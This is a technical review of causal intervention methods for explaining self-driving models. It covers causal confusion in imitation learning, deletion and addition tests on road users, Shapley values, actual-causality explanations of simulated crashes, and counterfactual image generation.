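# Causal interventions as a way to explain self-driving systems: prospects and open problems

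## Why intervene on a driving model, and the three obstacles

Many current self-driving systems use a driving model, a neural network that takes in sensor data or a description of the scene and outputs a driving decision or a planned path for the car it controls (the ego vehicle). The network contains millions of learned numbers, and no line of code corresponds to "brake for pedestrians". Engineers can therefore inspect every number in the calculation and still not know whether a pedestrian at the kerb affected the decision to brake.

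One way to test whether a pedestrian affects a driving model's plan is to erase the pedestrian from the input, leave the rest alone, run the network again and compare the two plans. This is an intervention, which means setting one variable to a chosen value, leaving the process that produces the outcome unchanged, and observing the result. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) surveyed ways of explaining driving models and found that few researchers had tried interventions. The version published in 2022 gives three reasons why they are hard: the altered input has to look real, the altered scene has to be coherent, and someone has to specify how the car should have driven in it.

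### Three kinds of driving model

Engineers long built driving software as a chain of separate modules for detecting objects, forecasting their motion, planning and control. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* that early mistakes grow as they pass through such a chain, and that hand-written rules fail in unusual scenes. Learned driving models replace part or all of the chain. Their most important property for someone who wants to intervene is how easy the input is to edit.

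Intervening is easiest in models that take a structured top-down scene as input. ChauffeurNet, which Waymo researchers published in 2019, receives a stack of top-down images, each showing one kind of information, such as lanes, speed limits, the state of the traffic lights, or the surrounding cars. Other software has already detected the cars and drawn them in, so a researcher can remove a car by deleting its shape from the image.

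End-to-end models take raw camera images as input. NVIDIA's PilotNet maps video directly to the vehicle's controls, while most newer models predict a path, as a list of points the car should reach, and leave steering and pedals to a conventional controller. The images don't contain a separate shape for each car that could simply be deleted. Removing a car means replacing thousands of pixels, along with its shadow and any reflection, and filling in the road behind it, which the camera never recorded.

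Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also take in images, but they output text about the scene as well as a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is an example, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the design. The model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, then writes a few words linking a driving decision to its causes. A second network, the action expert, uses the internal state computed from the images and text to refine random noise step by step into values for acceleration and curvature, which determine the path. Researchers can therefore also intervene on a VLA's written reasons, though whether those reasons affect the path is an open question for any given model.

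### What a driving score leaves open

The usual way to train a driving model is imitation. An expert drives, the car records pairs of observation $o$ and action $a$, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until its actions $\pi_\theta(o)$ match the expert's as closely as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(o), a)\big]$$

The problem is that the average is over $d_{\pi^*}$, the situations the expert encountered. Once the model drives, its own actions determine what the cameras record next. A low error on recordings held back from training therefore does not by itself establish that the model can drive, as *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) points out.

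It also doesn't show what the model relies on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. One network is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. An identical network is trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake only when the indicator is already lit. It has mistaken an effect of braking for the cause, a fault called causal confusion. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains this fault by a hidden common cause. Some hazard made the expert brake, which also lit the indicator, so the two occur together in the recordings.

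The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in real training runs. They reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same design to drive in the video game GTA V, one with the car's past positions among its inputs and one without. The network with past positions predicted the held-out recordings better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove clearly worse. It covered little more than half the distance, 144.92 against 268.95, and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision figures vary widely, and the results show a problem without establishing its cause, since nobody changed the history on its own to see how the network responded.

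Benchmarks have become much harder since then, but a high score still doesn't show what a planner relies on. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. These memories contain the road layout, and perhaps how busy the place tends to be, but nothing about current traffic. On the first version of NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores a single four-second plan, the planner scored 93.7 with cameras, 91.1 with memories and 72.9 with neither. The ego status, the car's own speed and acceleration at the start of the test, explains much of how the planner scores so well without seeing current traffic. If the human driver in the recording had already begun to brake for a red light, those numbers already reflect the braking.

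On Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill and drives far longer routes in a simulator, the same substitution cut the score from 61.0 to 34.7. So the problem depends on the benchmark. Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner to use the memories, so the original DrivoR may well react to traffic, but its NAVSIM score would barely change if it did not.

Developers still cite causal confusion when a model does well on recordings but badly in closed-loop tests, where its actions affect the scene. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the drop to noise in the expert's paths, and *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) to designs that let the planning part of the network use the ego status as a shortcut. Either could be right, but small errors also accumulate once a car strays from the expert's path, and the score alone can't show which of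 these three problems caused the drop.

### Saliency maps and interventions

Saliency maps are a popular tool for looking inside a model. They highlight the parts of an image to which the model's output is most sensitive. NVIDIA researchers drew such maps for PilotNet, and the maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and nearby cars. Zablocki and colleagues caution that some saliency methods act like edge detectors even on an untrained network with random weights. Different methods also produce different maps for the same decision, and it isn't obvious which is correct.

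Even a correct map only shows *where* the model is sensitive. A bright patch over a pedestrian leaves open whether the car would have driven on had she stood a metre further back, or faced the other way, or stayed at home. An intervention shows *what* change alters the decision. Write $f$ for the driving model, $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for the altered one. The basic comparison is then

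$$f(x) \quad \text{against} \quad f(x')$$

with the same network on both sides.

Researchers use this comparison in two directions. They can choose the change (no pedestrian) and see what happens to the plan. Or they can choose a different output $y'$, say "go" instead of "stop", and search for the smallest plausible change to the input that produces it. The result of such a search is a counterfactual explanation. A common recipe, which goes back to Wachter and colleagues in 2017, looks for the $x'$ that minimises

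$$\lambda\, d\big(f(x'), y'\big) + d(x, x')$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much reaching the desired output counts against staying close to the original. The answer need not be unique. Removing the pedestrian and widening the road might each turn "stop" into "go", and an engineer who receives only one of these explanations gets a partial picture.

Saliency maps and interventions overlap. Some saliency methods grey out patches of the image and record how the output changes, which is a crude intervention. The PilotNet team also used an intervention to check their own maps. Shifting only the highlighted regions of the image changed the steering angle significantly, while shifting everything else hardly changed it. This test is much better evidence than the maps alone that PilotNet steers by the highlighted regions.

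It is better because it bears on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output rather than how plausible it sounds. People who rate explanations can easily reward plausibility instead. Zablocki (2025), in a later talk titled *Explaining vision-based driving models*, rated saliency maps and self-explaining models as not faithful and counterfactual explanations as faithful. That rating is fair in a narrow sense, because the model did produce $f(x')$ when it received $x'$, but people can still misinterpret the result. If the edit that removed the pedestrian also left a smear on the road, the smear may have changed the plan, and "it stopped for the pedestrian" may be false.

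### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides such questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

| Level | Symbol | A driving question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid x)$ | When a pedestrian stands at the kerb, how often does the car brake? |
| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If someone places a pedestrian at the kerb, will the car brake? |
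| Counterfactual | $P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$ | Yesterday the car braked here with a pedestrian at the kerb. Would it have driven on had the kerb been empty? |

The expression $do(x)$ means that someone sets the variable to $x$ instead of waiting for it to take that value. The last symbol is the probability that the outcome would have been $y'$ had the variable been $x'$, given that the variable was in fact $x$ and the outcome was $y$.

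All three rest on a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a set of background variables $U$ with a probability distribution, a set of variables $V$ that the model accounts for, and one function for each variable in $V$. Each function, $v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$, computes its variable from the variable's direct causes $pa_i$ and background factors $u_i$. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant and leaving the others unchanged.

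The brake indicator shows what this buys. For the human expert the equations are

$$\text{brake} \leftarrow \text{hazard}, \qquad \text{light} \leftarrow \text{brake}$$

When the brake light is on, the driver is almost certainly braking, so $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light})$ is close to 1. Suppose we wire the bulb to the battery so that it always glows. The driver's equation for braking does not contain the light, so, as *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) works out, $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light}))$ equals $P(\text{brake})$, which is far below 1. The confused imitator has a different equation, $\text{brake} \leftarrow \text{light}$, so the same rewiring makes it brake. This one intervention distinguishes the imitator from the expert, which recordings of the expert can't do because the light and the hazard always appear together in them.

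Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, data from one level of the causal hierarchy leave questions at a higher level undetermined. More hours of recorded driving would therefore not help answer questions about interventions. Pearl adds that ordinary experiments do not settle counterfactual questions either, because a patient who took a drug cannot relive the same day without it.

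Causal questions are relatively easy to answer for a driving model. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who has a system's mechanisms can compute any causal answer directly, and the owner of a neural network has its mechanism, down to the last parameter. If the car has logged its exact input, engineers can replay a past decision with one thing changed. They do have to hold the random parts fixed. A model such as Alpamayo-R1, which produces its path by refining noise, may plan two different paths for the same scene, and an engineer who draws fresh noise for the second run could mistake that difference for the effect of the edit. With the noise held fixed, interventional and counterfactual questions about the network require the same calculation, which is probably one reason the literature uses the two words so loosely.

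### Two questions in one "why"

This convenience doesn't extend to the road. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes hard at a shadow under a bridge and a van runs into it from behind. "Why did it happen?" can mean what made the model output this plan, or what caused the collision. Replaying the scene without the shadow largely answers the first question. For the second, Pearl describes a test used in civil courts, under which a defendant is to blame if the injury would more likely than not have been avoided but for the defendant's action. Applying it here means judging whether the van would have stopped in time if the ego vehicle had braked more gently, or if the van's driver had kept a longer distance. That requires a model of the van, its driver and the road surface, which the ego vehicle's network doesn't contain.

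The two answers can come apart completely. A model can brake for exactly the right reason and the van can still hit the car.

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) object to a related confusion in work on driving models that use language. They argue that much of what this work calls counterfactual reasoning is about interventions, because it asks how the action might change given the current observation. A true counterfactual asks how something that has already happened would have gone under different conditions. They therefore built their own tests from videos of accidents, so that they could ask whether the accident would have occurred without its cause. This corrects the terminology, but the questions are now about events on the road, so a model could answer them perfectly and still choose its own actions on other grounds.

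### The three obstacles

Although interventions are informative, Zablocki and colleagues found few examples in driving. These included removing objects from ChauffeurNet's drawn input, the PilotNet test, and a method that erased road users from video to find out which one had made the driver stop. They also included STEEX, which generated counterfactual images for a much simplified model with two outputs, "stop" and "move forward". Their explanation for the shortage reflects the tools of 2022, when generating convincing images of street scenes was still difficult.

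**Realism.** Cameras and laser scanners produce inputs with an enormous number of values, and an altered input must still be something the sensors could plausibly have recorded. A naive search for the smallest change that flips the decision fails this requirement because it finds faint pixel noise, invisible to people, that changes the output but explains nothing. Tools for removing objects from video existed, but Zablocki and colleagues knew of no one who had used this kind of realistic editing to explain driving models. They exempted models that take a top-down scene as input from the realism requirement, since synthetic inputs work just as well for them.

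**Coherence.** The parts of a traffic scene depend on one another. If a light turns from green to red, for example, cars should stop and pedestrians should start to cross. A researcher who edits only the light creates a scene that would rarely occur in reality. Making the edit realistic requires simulating how everything else would have reacted, and therefore knowing the causal structure of traffic. Zablocki and colleagues hoped that methods for learning this structure from video would help, but nobody had yet adapted them to real driving data.

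**Annotation.** Even a realistic and coherent altered scene has no record of what a good driver would do, because nobody drove in it. An expert would have to imagine the steering, the braking or the whole path, and Zablocki and colleagues doubted that people can do this well. They wanted such annotations for training models on altered scenes and evaluating them there. Comparing $f(x)$ with $f(x')$ is enough to find out whether the pedestrian changed the plan, but claiming that the model should have reacted differently requires an expert.

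## Removing or adding one road user and comparing the plans

Erasing one pedestrian and comparing the two plans measures only that pedestrian's effect. Repeating the test for every road user in the scene ranks them by their effect on the plan. Structured inputs make the deletions easy. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic, every road user has a flag at each time step that shows whether its measurements are valid. Setting all of a car's flags to false removes it completely.

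The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the driving model on the unaltered scene and keep its plan.
2. Delete one object, leave everything else as it was, and run the model again.
3. Measure the distance between the two plans.
4. Put the object back, do the same for the next one, and rank the objects by their distances.

The usual measure of distance is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of two paths. If $p_k$ is where the original plan puts the car at moment $k$, and $p'_k$ is where the new plan puts it at the same moment, then

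$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert p_k - p'_k \rVert$$

Autoware, an open-source driving system that one of these experiments used and others could have used, plans five seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second, so $K$ is 50. An ADE of 0 means that deleting the road user did not change the plan. On a straight road, fairly gentle, steady braking at about 1.4 m/s² would produce an ADE of 6 m.

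However, the average doesn't show how the plan changed. The same 6 m could come from braking, speeding up or taking another lane. A small value can also matter a lot, since half a metre sideways may determine whether the car clears a cyclist. Engineers can use the ranking to choose which pairs of plans to look at, but they still have to inspect those plans.

### Early experiments

The first tests of this kind were done by hand, on a handful of scenes, to settle a specific worry.

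ChauffeurNet, the Waymo planner with a top-down input, receives the car's own past positions along with the scene. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) pointed out that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the past positions already show the car slowing down, so they hid those positions in half of the training examples. They ran the finished model in simulation on 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign drawn in, and on 20 with and without other vehicles, and it behaved correctly in every one. This is good evidence that the model responded to stop signs and stopped cars in those scenes, but it doesn't show that hiding the past positions helped, because they ran this test only on the final model.

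Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, automated the search for the object that made the car stop. They trained a network on dashboard video from Honda to output "Go" or "Stop". Whenever the car had stopped, they deleted each tracked vehicle or pedestrian in turn and picked the one whose deletion gave the highest score for "Go". Because the input was video, deleting an object meant masking part of the image, which raises the problem of realism.

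They compared these picks with human annotations of what had made the driver stop or swerve. Accuracy was 81.0% in congestion, 43.0% for crossing vehicles, 39.8% for parked vehicles and 27.0% for crossing pedestrians. Picking an object at random scored between 5.5% and 15.1%. The measure is strict because it also requires the chosen object's outline to match the annotated outline closely.

Part of the success came from how Li and colleagues trained the network. They deleted random objects from "Go" scenes, assuming that a driver who went ahead would also have done so with one pedestrian fewer. This raised accuracy for crossing pedestrians from 18.9% to 27.0%. They couldn't do the same with "Stop" scenes. If the ego vehicle is waiting behind another car at a red light, for example, we don't know what the driver would have done without that car there.

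The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the annotation records what stopped the human driver, while the deletion test picks out what makes the network output "Stop". In one case that Li and colleagues count as an error, the driver was waiting to turn right, but the network had apparently misjudged where the car was going, and the test picked a white pickup truck instead of the annotated car. That may also be a correct explanation of a network that was reacting to the wrong vehicle.

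In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) instead deleted the road users that should *not* matter. Five people watched each 20-second recording from the Waymo dataset and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. A road user counted as relevant if at least one of the five marked it, yet on average only 13% of road users did.

This design avoids the annotation problem. If a parked car across the street didn't influence the driver, the recorded path is still a good reference response (the path judged right in the altered scene) after that car is removed, so nobody has to imagine a new one.

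Roelofs and colleagues tested trajectory predictors, networks that forecast where a vehicle will go. Here the vehicle was the recording car itself, so the forecast is close to a plan. Each predictor outputs six paths, and its error is the average displacement error (ADE) between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed this error by 25% to 38% of its original value, depending on the model. For one predictor, MultiPath++, the error in each scene changed by 0.141 m on average, but the average error rose only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m because improvements in some scenes largely offset deteriorations in others. The error changed very little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and by as much as 8 m.

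The models distinguished relevant from irrelevant road users to some extent. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 m on average across models, and deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 m. But deleting *all* the irrelevant ones changed it by 0.131 m, nearly as much as deleting the relevant ones.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons. The predictors may have overfitted, or such empty scenes may have been rare in training. The predictors may also use parked cars to infer where the road is, although they receive a map. In one example, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road after the irrelevant cars were removed. So a large ADE after a deletion can mean that the car mattered, or that the scene without it was unfamiliar to the network. Deleting one object at a time reduces the risk of an unfamiliar scene because it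 changes the scene less.

Newer predictors look better on this test. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the deletions on two of them, MTR and EDA. Deleting irrelevant road users changed the error by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, while deleting relevant ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. In the 2022 models, the two kinds of deletion had almost the same effect. The difference between the newer and older models is large, though the comparison is rough because Jost and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data.

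### Adding one car to an empty road

Deleting one road user at a time fails when two have the same effect. If two pedestrians block the car's path, deleting either one leaves the other in the way, so the plan stays the same. Roelofs and colleagues gave this as a reason for relying on human judgement instead of an automatic ranking.

Li and colleagues ran into the same problem with a group of pedestrians. Their method gave everyone in the group a high score, even though the car should have stopped with one person fewer. They suspected that masking one pedestrian had also blurred the neighbours. When they painted each person out by hand and ran the network without the mask, the scores fell, so the high scores had probably come from a flaw in the deletion.

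In *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) instead begin with an empty road and add one object at a time. Their test site is a T-junction without traffic lights, taken from a map in the driving simulator CARLA. It has one lane in each direction and a speed limit of 50 km/h. The traffic simulator SUMO supplies the other cars.

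For each scene, they place an ego vehicle at random and have Autoware plan a path on the empty road. They then insert a single car, with its path over the next ten seconds, and have Autoware plan again. The ADE between the two plans is that car's relevance. They repeat this for every car within 300 m in 10,000 scenes and obtain values from 0 to 10.4 m. They feed the cars directly into Autoware's planning modules, so the results cover planning but not whether the sensors would have detected the cars.

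In one scene, the ego vehicle approaches the junction at 50 km/h and is due to go straight on, while a car from the left is about to turn left across its path. Autoware plans to slow down, and the ADE between the plans with and without the other car is 6.1 m. In a second scene, the other car stops before the junction and gives way. The two plans are then identical, so the car's relevance is 0, although human annotators of an earlier dataset labelled a car in this position as relevant.

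Lusvarghi and colleagues conclude that direct measurement is more accurate than human labels. That is true for identifying what changed Autoware's plan, which annotators have no way of knowing. But the annotators were asked whether an object *could* influence the driving. Autoware had also received the other car's true future path, which showed that the car would give way. No real car has that information. A planner that had to predict the path might well slow down, and a careful driver would watch the other car for the same reason.

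Replanning for every object is slow. Autoware takes about 160 ms per plan, and Lusvarghi and colleagues give a figure of 150 ms for *DROID* (2021), an extended version of Li and colleagues' method. Lusvarghi's team therefore trained a small model made of decision trees to predict the ADE from the two cars' positions, speeds and intended routes. The model takes 0.9 ms per object, so 30 objects, roughly the most that a car may detect with its own sensors, take 27 ms instead of 4.8 seconds.

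On scenes held back from training, the fast model's typical error (root mean square) was 0.5 m, and its predictions accounted for 79% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.79$). This is accurate enough to separate a car with an ADE of 6 m from one with an ADE of 0, but too coarse for the paper's own definition, which counts a car as relevant if its ADE is at all above 0. The fast model also predicts the result of an intervention instead of measuring it, so it can be wrong about Autoware in a way that the original measurement can't. It covers only one junction, with no pedestrians or cyclists.

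Its speed did let Lusvarghi and colleagues run an analysis that would be tedious with Autoware itself. They divided the surroundings into 2 m by 2 m squares and estimated the highest relevance that a car in each square could have. Cars behind the ego vehicle never mattered. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 20 km/h greatly raised the relevance values but did not change which squares were relevant.

### Redundant causes and joint causes

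Adding objects solves the problem of the two pedestrians, but it creates the opposite one. Some simple numbers show how.

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to turn left at a T-junction and two cars are approaching. Either car alone makes it wait, which shifts its plan by 6 m from the empty-road plan. Both together also shift it by 6 m, because the ego vehicle can't wait any more than it already does. Deleting one car from the full scene changes nothing, so each scores 0. Adding one car to the empty road changes the plan by 6 m, so each scores 6. The cars are redundant causes. (Lusvarghi and colleagues say that the two cars confound each other, but a confounder is normally a common cause of two things, and neither car causes the other here.)

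Suppose the ego vehicle is on a two-lane road behind a slow car. If the next lane is free, it overtakes without losing speed. If another car occupies that lane, the ego vehicle has to brake, and its plan covers 6 m less than the overtaking plan. The two cars are joint causes of the braking. Neither shortens the plan on its own, so adding each one separately to an empty road reveals no cause. Removing either car from the full scene restores the 6 m, so a deletion test identifies both as causes.

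The second example counts only distance lost along the road. With the ordinary ADE, the slow car would get a score even on its own, because overtaking moves the path sideways, and that score would reflect the lane change rather than the braking.

A standard compromise is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players. Imagine adding the road users to the empty road one by one and noting how much the outcome changes as each arrives. The Shapley value of a road user is its average contribution over all possible orders of arrival. If $v(S)$ is the outcome with only the road users in the set $S$ present, and there are $n$ of them in the full set $N$, then road user $i$ gets

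$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

At the T-junction, whichever car is added first contributes 6 m and the other contributes nothing. Each car is first in half of the orders, so each contributes 3 m on average. On the two-lane road, the car added second contributes all 6 m, and the average is again 3 m each.

| Scene | Either car alone | Both cars | Score by deletion | Score by addition | Shapley value |
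|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction, either car is enough | 6 m | 6 m | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Slow car ahead and next lane occupied | 0 m | 6 m | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The Shapley value identifies every cause in these examples, but it is the same for two opposite situations. Running both deletion and addition distinguishes them and takes only about 60 runs for 30 objects. Even this combination fails when there are three cars and any two are enough to make the ego vehicle wait. Deletion and addition then both score every car 0, while each car's Shapley value is 2.

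Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, introduced Shapley values to trajectory prediction. They first had to decide how to represent an absent road user. Researchers in other fields often replace a missing input with an average or random value, but a car at an average position is still present in the scene. Makansi and colleagues instead effectively removed the neighbour by cutting its connection to the target, the road user whose path the network predicts. On the usual pedestrian and driving datasets, the predictors relied on the target's own past path and made no use of its neighbours. On recordings of sports players, who react to each other constantly, the neighbours did contribute to the predictions.

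Jost and colleagues found that neighbours do influence newer predictors, though often for the worse. The average error of a predictor called QEANet was 1.053 m with all neighbours present and 1.116 m with none. It fell to 0.961 m with only the neighbours identified as helpful by their Shapley values. That last figure is somewhat optimistic, because picking the helpful neighbours requires knowing the true path in advance. Both studies also divide up the error of the forecast rather than the forecast itself, so a neighbour can change the predicted path a lot and still score near zero if the new path is about equally wrong.

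More troublingly, when Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting points, the five networks disagreed about which neighbours were helpful almost as much as chance would predict. Each network was still consistent with itself from run to run. A ranking of road users therefore describes one trained network, and a developer can't assume it will hold after retraining.

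### Searching for sets of causes

The examples with two and three cars suggest looking for sets of road users instead of scoring each one separately, but there are many possible sets. At Autoware's 160 ms per plan, testing them in a scene with 30 objects would take the following times.

| What to delete | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each object | 30 | 5 seconds |
| Each pair | 435 | 70 seconds |
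| Every possible subset | about 1.07 billion | 5.4 years |

Calculating exact Shapley values also requires all the subsets. Jost and colleagues use a common shortcut, averaging over a random sample of the orders in which objects can be added. A hundred orders of 30 objects would take 3,000 runs, or eight minutes, which is practical for an engineer but too slow for use in a moving car.

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), a group at King's College London and Rice University, search for sets directly in simulated crashes. Their simulated car has a neural controller and drives on a track full of fixed obstacles. They draw on the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of one particular past event. In its standard example, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest. Either match would have been enough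 to burn it down, so the fire doesn't depend on either arsonist alone, but both count as causes under the theory.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) present two relevant definitions together in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*.

- A *sufficient explanation* is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, with no obstacle to spare.
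- A *necessary explanation* is a set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash, again with none to spare.

These definitions separate two cases that the Shapley value does not distinguish. At the T-junction, each approaching car is a sufficient explanation for waiting, and the only necessary explanation contains both cars. On the two-lane road, the slow car and its neighbour together form the only sufficient explanation, and each of them alone is a necessary one. This use of "necessary" may seem odd at first, because a scene can have several necessary explanations and removing any one of them is enough to change the plan.

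Yaacov and colleagues analyse a crash that can be reproduced with only obstacles 3, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to reproduce it. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it. Removing obstacle 6 would too, but that isn't a useful explanation because obstacle 6 is the one the car hit.

An explanation should specify which crash it explains. Elimelech and colleagues show a run in which deleting an obstacle lets the car drive on and hit a different one. They therefore count a crash as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle, and they leave out obstacles that the car never observed. This rule is awkward for necessary explanations, because a deletion that merely sends the car into another obstacle also counts as preventing the original crash.

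Yaacov and colleagues find a necessary explanation without trying every set of obstacles. They first make 50 random deletions and note which sets prevent the crash when deleted, then discard any that contain a smaller successful set. Each obstacle receives a score of $1/m$, where $m$ is the size of the smallest remaining set that includes it. The algorithm deletes obstacles in order of this score until the crash disappears, then searches the deleted obstacles for a smaller set that also works. Poor scores slow the search, but deleting the resulting set still prevents the crash.

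They tested this on 15 kinds of track in two simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles, and barred the algorithm from removing the obstacle that the car had hit. The algorithm needed fewer simulation runs than exhaustive search in every setting, but the reduction varied widely. With 19 obstacles, runs fell from 402 to 161 on one LiteRacer track and only from 340 to 324 on MetaDrive's curve. Elimelech and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with sufficient explanations, where guided search needed fewer runs than exhaustive search once a scene was crowded. With 6 obstacles, guided search took a median of 237 runs, mostly because of 200 sampling runs at the start, while exhaustive search took 64. With 15 obstacles, guided search took 399 and exhaustive search took 1,152.

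Yaacov and colleagues then used necessary explanations to repair crashes, by looking for a scene where the car no longer crashes in the same way and that is as close as possible to the original. Their method uses a third of its simulation runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in them. They compared it with moving obstacles at random and with DeCaF, which learns a model of the system's behaviour from earlier passing and failing runs and uses that model to guide its search.

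With 400 runs on LiteRacer, both their method and random search succeeded every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. On MetaDrive, which is harder, none of the three succeeded every time, but their method had the highest success rate. Its clearer advantage was that it changed the original scene less. On one LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42 for their method, 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. DeCaF did better in the occasional setting, and the two were about equal when fewer runs were allowed. Their method took about as long as random search, and DeCaF generally took longer.

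Deleting obstacles one at a time can still give several of them the same score. In one crash from *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), removing any one of five obstacles prevents the collision, so all five get the top score of 1. The researchers therefore shift obstacles by random amounts and score each one by $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the smallest change involving that obstacle that altered the outcome. The three obstacles that suffice to reproduce the crash then score 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, while the other two score 0.38 and 0.36. On nearly all the tracks tested, complete sufficient explanations appeared earlier in this ranking than in the ranking by deletion. However, all of these obstacles are stationary, so shifting one has no effect on the others, whereas moving one car in traffic usually affects other cars.

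## Making altered camera images realistic

Most of the interventions described so far deleted an entry from a list of road users or a shape from a drawn scene. Removing a pedestrian from a camera image requires changing pixels, and the model may respond to a flaw in the edited image instead of to the pedestrian's absence. This problem is worst when a computer chooses the change, as in the search for a counterfactual explanation.

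### Adversarial perturbations

A search for the smallest pixel change that switches a self-driving system's decision from "stop" to "go" usually finds noise too faint for people to see. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation.

A simple way to produce one is the fast gradient sign method. It moves every number in the image by the same tiny step $\eta$, up or down, whichever brings the output closer to the target $y'$:

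$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \eta \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y')\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the output is from the target, and its gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which way to move each number.

Tiny changes to the numbers in an image can add up to a large change in a network's output because there are so many numbers. A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels contains 393,216. If the score for "go" were a weighted sum of those numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and every weight were either 0.001 or -0.001, then moving each number by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score would raise it by about 1.5. A change of 1/255 is the smallest an ordinary image file can store. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.0025. Real networks are more complicated, but over such short distances they often behave roughly like a weighted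 sum.

An adversarial perturbation meets the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation because it changes the decision while keeping the image very close to the original. It shows an engineer that the network is fragile, which matters for security, but not whether the car stopped for the light or for the pedestrian. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) therefore also require plausibility, meaning that the altered image must look like it could have come from the same source as the real ones.

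One remedy is to train a network that resists such perturbations, but Oueslati and colleagues point out that these networks are often considerably less accurate. The explanation would also be about the new network rather than the one in the car, which the engineer wanted to understand. Most researchers restrict the search instead.

### Searching with an image generator

An image generator $G$ is a network that turns a fairly short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, into a picture. A generator trained on street scenes produces something like a street scene for most codes, and it can't easily produce a photograph covered in carefully chosen invisible noise. So the computer searches over codes instead of pixels. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, look for the code that minimises

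$$L_{\text{decision}}\big(f(G(z)), y'\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(z, z_0)$$

The code $z_0$ reproduces the original photograph, so $G(z_0) \approx x$. The decision loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network $f$ assigns to the target decision. If the target is "go" and the network assigns it a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6; at 99% it is 0.01. The distance loss measures how far the code has moved from $z_0$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalize that movement. A large $\lambda$ keeps the picture close to the original but may leave the decision unchanged.

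The search starts at $z_0$ and adjusts the code in small steps (100 in STEEX) while both networks stay fixed. Each step uses the gradient of the decision, so the engineer needs access to the gradients of the network $f$.

Jacob and colleagues also ran the search without the distance term, using face portraits and a network that detects smiles. In an automatic face comparison, 97.6% of the altered portraits still matched the original person when the search included the term, compared with 65.2% when it didn't. An altered portrait isn't much use as an explanation if it changes the person as well as the smile, and neither is an altered driving scene that changes the street.

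### STEEX, OCTET and SAFE

The early methods for street scenes differ mainly in what they allow the search to change.

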